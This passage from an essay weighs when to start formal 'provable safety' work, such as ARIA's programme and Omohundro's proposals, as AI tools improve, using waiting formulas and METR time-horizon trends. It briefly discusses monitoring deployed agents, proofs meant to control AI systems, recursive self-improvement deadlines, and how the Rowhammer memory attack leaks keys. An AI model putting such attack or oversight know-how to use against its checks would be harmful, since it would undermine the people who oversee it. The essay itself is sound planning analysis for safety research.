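He was also forecasting what other people would pay for. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate programming and proof, and £18 million is very little compared with their budgets. That made it sensible for ARIA to spend its money elsewhere, but it doesn't mean that everyone could wait, since somebody still had to do the work.

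The same reasoning could count against the tools that ARIA chose to keep funding. Prove2Me already lets many agents work on one large body of proof in Lean, which is part of what Ammann wants from the new database. The new language is slower to develop than the cybersecurity projects, because nobody can redesign it every eight weeks. Its theory teams are meant to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation. In September 2026, more than two years after the programme began, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed at least 11 of the theory projects as active. The new language might suit AI agents better than Lean does, or it might arrive after everyone has settled on Lean.

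ARIA's move away from energy grids and clinical trials is poor evidence for waiting for autoformalisation, because its main reasons had no bearing on whether an AI system will soon write good models of a grid. One was the threat from attackers with openly available AI. Another, which Ammann gives in the new thesis, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so making society more resilient seemed a better use of the programme.

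Some of the postponed work also looks slow for reasons that better AI may not change. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began developing methods for applications under the original plan. One of ARIA's teams, led by the start-up HASH, studied how medicines get from factories to patients. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems for them. AI could probably have written the models faster, but companies would still have had to explain how they work and let the team try the results.

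## Calculating when to start if AI tools keep improving

If tools improve fast enough, a team that waits can finish a job sooner than a team that starts today. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works through the arithmetic for computers, at a time when the computing power that a given budget could buy was doubling every 18 months. If a calculation would take 40 months on a current computer, its owner could wait two years, buy a new computer and still finish by month 40.

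### The best time to start

Let W be the number of months a job would take at today's speed, and T the number of months in which the tools double in speed. After a wait of s months the tools are 2^(s/T) times as fast. If the team keeps the same tools from then on, it finishes at

F(s) = s + W × 2^(−s/T).

Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shrinks the second. The finish is earliest where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative, 1 − (W ln 2 / T) × 2^(−s/T), equals zero. That happens when 2^(s/T) = W ln 2 / T, so the best wait is

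s* = T log₂(W ln 2 / T).

By then the tools are W ln 2 / T times as fast as they are today, so the work takes T / ln 2 months, however big the job was. If a job would take less than T / ln 2 months today, the formula gives a negative wait, so the team should start at once. With computers doubling in speed every 18 months, that threshold was 26 months. Gottbrath and colleagues calculate that putting off a 41.2-month job for a year would save a little over three months.

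Suppose that the translation and proofs for a formal model would take a team 60 months with today's AI, and that the AI doubles in speed every 3.6 months. The 60 is only an illustration, and the 3.6 needs a long caveat, given below. The team would finish soonest by waiting 12.7 months before starting. The work would then take 5.2 months, so the team would finish 17.9 months from now instead of 60.

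In *Interstellar Travel* (2006), Kennedy applied the same kind of reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, if growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, for a journey of 145 years. The "incentive trap" is that a civilisation may keep putting off the voyage because it always expects a faster ship to overtake the one it could launch now. But the formula gives a best date to leave, after which waiting for a faster ship means arriving later. In a passage quoted on the website Centauri Dreams, Kennedy adds that travellers shouldn't wait for a breakthrough beyond the known rate of growth.

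### Tools that improve during the work

A starship has to make the whole journey with the engine it left with, but a team that uses AI can switch to each new model as it comes out, so the result is very different.

If the speed at time t is 2^(t/T), the work done between a start at s and a finish at f is the area under that curve, (T / ln 2) × (2^(f/T) − 2^(s/T)). Setting this equal to W and solving for f gives

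f = T log₂(2^(s/T) + W ln 2 / T).

A team that starts the 60-month job now finishes after 13.1 months. A team that starts six months later finishes after 14.0 months. Both times are shorter than the 17.9 months a team would need if it had to keep the tools it started with.

On this assumption, waiting never makes the project finish sooner, because a team that has already started also gets the better tools. The reason to wait is to save labour. A team that starts six months later finishes 25 days later, but works for 8 months instead of 13. The early team does about 19% of the job in its first six months, and by the end its tools could do the same amount in less than a month.

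The formula that assumes fixed tools still suits decisions that lock people into their tools, such as buying a cluster of chips or fine-tuning a specialised model that nobody will have the money to retrain. ARIA's cancelled non-profit would have been close to such a case.

### Adding work that AI does not speed up

Suppose the same project also needs 24 months of serial work, such as field measurements, which can go on alongside the translation and proofs. A team that starts everything now finishes at month 24, and one that starts everything six months later finishes at month 30. Without the serial work, the same delay pushed the finish back by only 25 days.

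The two kinds of work don't have to start together. If the measurements start now, the translation and proofs could begin as late as month 23.4 and still be ready by month 24. A sensible team would leave a larger margin, but starting the translation and proofs much earlier would gain little.

In practice, some formal work has to come before the measurements, because people need to know what to measure. Suppose the definitions would take 6 months at today's speed, and the 24 months of measurement can't start until they are ready. A team that starts now has its definitions after 4.0 months and finishes measuring at month 28.0. A team that starts six months late finishes at month 31.6, only 3.6 months later, because better tools help it complete the definitions faster.

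AI companies see a similar effect in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments when they use AI agents, but cautions that overall progress probably won't speed up as much because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### What the doubling time measures

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) estimates that AI models' time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long the agent spends on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If a model's horizon rises from 10 hours to 20, it can do longer jobs, but it may be no quicker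 at the 10-hour ones.

For a large formalisation, progress may look more like a jump. Suppose AI is no help for 18 months and then becomes able to do the whole job in one month. A team that starts by hand today will have done 18 of its 60 months of work when the jump comes, and AI will finish the other 70% in three weeks. A team that did nothing for 18 months will finish nine days later. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem went roughly like this, and in such cases the case for waiting is even stronger. But if the jump never comes, the team that waited will have lost 18 months.

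The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of progress on METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the bias this could cause remains untested.

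Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to convert the time a task takes people into how hard it is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

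METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. Writing a model of a hospital is messier than turning textbooks into Lean, which is closer to METR's tasks.

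There is also evidence that progress is speeding up. METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

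Nobody has measured how quickly working speed improves, so it makes sense to try slower rates. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) over its whole record. The last two rows of the table are guesses at how slowly working speed might improve. The table's figures are in months and all assume the same 60 months of translation and proofs.

| Doubling time | Best wait if tools are fixed at the start | Finish if tools keep improving: start now / six months late | Finish with 24 months of serial work alongside: start now / six months late |
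|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 12.7 | 13.1 / 14.0 | 24.0 / 30.0 |
| 6.5 | 17.4 | 18.8 / 19.8 | 24.0 / 30.0 |
| 12 | 21.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 25.9 / 30.0 |
| 24 | 19.0 | 34.8 / 37.1 | 34.8 / 37.1 |

The case for delaying the translation and proofs still holds if T is much longer. Even if speed doubles only every two years, starting them six months later means finishing them 2.3 months later. When T is 3.6 or 6.5 months, the serial work determines when the project finishes, but when T is 24 months, the translation and proofs do. People who expect AI to improve quickly therefore have the strongest reason to start on the measurements now.

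All these figures assume that the growth continues. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on computer simulation, does the same waiting calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If AI tools stopped improving tomorrow, a six-month delay would make every part of the project finish six months later.

### Which abilities come first

A single doubling time is too simple for the whole project. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but cautioned that other tasks may not have seen the same speed-up. Performance also varies within technical work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software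 that runs finished models.

METR has also tested AI models' judgement directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. World formalisation needs similar skills to design tests of a formal model and judge its definitions.

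Suppose that 48 of the 60 months of work are translation and proofs, for which tools double in speed every 3.6 months, and the other 12 are judgements about definitions, for which tools double in speed every 24 months. Two teams work on these in parallel. If both start now, the translation and proofs take 12.1 months and the definitions take 10.3. If both start six months late, the translation and proofs finish 13.1 months from now and the definitions finish 14.9 months from now. Waiting delays the translation and proofs by one month and the definitions by 4.6, so the definitions now determine when the project ends.

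*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post from soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, proposes a plan based on this unevenness. It disputes the common view that theoretical safety research is less relevant if powerful AI is coming soon. The post argues that AI would learn to write formal proofs before it became good at long-range planning, because a proof checker provides such a clean training signal. For a while, researchers would then have AI that was excellent at mathematics, and the scarce skill would be asking good questions. The post urges them to agree on formal definitions of the things they study, leave the proofs of known theorems for later, and prepare lists of 100 to 1,000 questions each.

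The post gave them two or three months. A commenter who broadly agreed thought the period could last several years, which was more accurate, since the largest formalisations came in August and September 2026. The post's author, an undergraduate, then spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that nobody had formalised most of the objects the questions would need, such as Nash equilibria and probabilistic networks. The project soon became too large for one person.

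The predicted order was about right, and METR's results on judgement suggest that the gap remains. But the advice is partly out of date, because AI can now write many of the definitions that a lone student could not. A researcher today should spend less time writing them and more time deciding which questions to ask. The gap also offers less safety than the post implies, because breaking into computer systems is another skill that a machine can score.

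### Ord on early and late labour

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked more generally when to work on a distant danger. He thought direct work was usually worth more later, because people are "nearsighted" about the future and may address the wrong risk or use the wrong method if they start early. Someone else might also have done the early work anyway, or better tools might have made it easier. For these reasons, Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have had later.

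Ord gives four reasons for early work. People can correct a bad course sooner. They can improve their own skills or organisations and benefit for longer. They can bring in more people and money, which Ord thought could be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning each stage must wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

Writing large models by hand is the sort of direct work that Ord would postpone, while choosing what to formalise is course setting. Tests and training examples are harder to classify, but they resemble self-improvement because they make later work faster. The formula above gives a rough idea of how much they might help. Suppose a team spends six months making examples and tests instead of translating, and this makes its AI tools 20% faster in its field than they would otherwise have been. It finishes the 60-month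 job after 13.2 months, almost level with a team that started translating at once. If the tools become twice as fast instead, it finishes after 11.4 months. The effort is wasted if the next general AI model would have been just as good without the examples.

Ord was writing when experts in a survey gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so he had 25 years or more in mind. Two of his reasons for delay are weaker now, because the danger is closer and people can see more clearly which systems might cause it. His other two reasons, that someone else will do the work and that better tools will make it easy, are much stronger.

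The importance of serial depth has changed most. Ord felt least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. A lead time that short hardly mattered over 25 years, but it would take up most of the time available if dangerous systems arrive within three years.

### Omohundro's case for preparing

Omohundro argued in 2024 that people should prepare for safety proofs because he expected them to become easy to produce. He wanted formal models of every engineering discipline. One mechanical design handbook he mentions is full of differential equations for gears, bearings and springs, with tables of measured values such as lubricant viscosity.

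Formalising the handbook can wait, for example, because its equations and measurements are already in print and turning them into Lean is mostly translation.

Omohundro's proposal for defending against adversaries is harder to put off. Engineers' models assume that nobody is trying to break the things they describe. A model of a steel beam is no use if an attacker has tampered with the beam's manufacture. A model of a memory chip as a grid of ones and zeros misses an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can expose cryptographic keys. The problem has got worse as chips have become denser. Omohundro wants a formal model of the underlying physics, from which AI could work out every dangerous pattern of access and rewrite programs to avoid them. AI can do the rewriting quickly, but someone has to test real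 chips to find out when their bits flip, and replacing the bad ones will take years.

He also suspected that society wouldn't make the change until AI had caused disasters. If he is right, that is another reason to prepare early. Governments will want something they can adopt quickly after a disaster, and a team that starts only then will have no measurements ready.

One person replied by asking whether he hoped to formalise social systems and human values too, and doubted that philosophy was moving fast enough for that to happen in time. The objection is serious for any guarantee that relies on a definition of harm, though it doesn't apply to memory chips. It applies at least as much to people who want to wait, unless they expect AI to settle the philosophy.

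### Deadlines

So far, a late finish has only been an inconvenience. But safety proofs are useful only if they are ready before the systems they are meant to control, and how soon those systems arrive also depends on how fast AI improves.

Suppose people will need the proofs once AI tools have doubled in speed five times, to 32 times today's speed. Five is arbitrary, but any fixed number gives the same pattern. The table shows the latest each part of the project can start and still meet the deadline, in months from now.

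| Doubling time | Deadline | Latest start for the translation and proofs | Latest start for 24 months of serial work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 18 | 15.7 | 6 months ago |
| 6.5 | 32.5 | 30.4 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 60 | 58.0 | 36 |

The translation and proofs can always wait until close to the deadline, because the AI progress that brings the danger nearer also speeds up this work. It doesn't speed up the serial work, which can wait three years if progress is slow but is already too late to finish in time if progress is fast.

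OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months away, can serve as a rough deadline. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards that target and has reached its earlier goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. The 2028 date is a company target rather than a forecast, and the system is supposed to work under human supervision. Still, people who favour safety guarantees would presumably like to have some before AI does most of the research on its own successors.

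With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a team could put off the 60 months of translation and proofs until September 2027 and still finish by March 2028. With a doubling time of 6.5 months, it would miss that deadline even if it started today. Two years of measurements would have had to begin around March 2026 to meet the same deadline.

Nobody knows the real deadline. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) recommends a bias towards early work in that situation, all else being equal, as a hedge against the danger arriving sooner than expected. If it does come early, people will have done little about it by then, so each extra month of work counts for more. Ord had missed this argument and later added it to his own essay as a major reason for direct work.

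How good a hedge it is depends on the kind of work. If a project is useful only when complete, a six-month delay does harm only if the deadline falls between the finishing dates with and without the delay. For the translation and proofs alone, that gap is 25 days, just over a year from now. For the 24 months of serial work, it runs from month 24 to month 30. If someone thinks there is a 15% chance of a deadline in those six months, waiting lowers their estimated chance of being ready in time by 15 percentage points.

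Cotton-Barratt's argument works better if a partly finished project is useful too. A formal model of a whole city that is 19% complete probably can't be used to certify anything, but a team that works on one firewall or one DNA synthesis machine at a time will have usable results whenever the deadline comes.

### If the deadline is very close

Some people think the time left is even shorter. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow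 it down.

If the deadline is 12 months away, a 24-month measurement programme will miss it whether it starts now or in the summer. Money and experts would do more good in work that produces results within weeks, such as testing current models for dangerous behaviour or monitoring the agents that companies already use. On this view, much of formalisation would not be worth starting, except for work with a short serial part, such as proofs about software that already has a specification.

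A standard reply is that people should plan for the cases where their work can make a difference. If the deadline is too close for the project to succeed, little is lost by having assumed it was further away. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the same people could have been doing something that would have helped. It also doesn't always favour starting now. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 12 or 36 months away. The 24 months of serial work fails in the first case, and in the second it succeeds even if it starts six months late. Starting today therefore helps only if the work overruns.

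Delaying the deadline would help more than any change to the schedule. If governments or companies paused AI development for a year, starting now, an 18-month deadline would move to 30 months. The two years of measurements would then fit with six months to spare. Even if AI tools did not improve during that year, the translation and proofs would be done by about month 24.

Omohundro signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but expected one to add a little time at best. He thought a pause would have lasting value only if humanity used it to work out the pieces of provable safety. A measurement programme can use the full year of a one-year pause only if somebody has already agreed to pay for it and the people who run the pumps, chips and laboratories have already agreed to let the researchers in.
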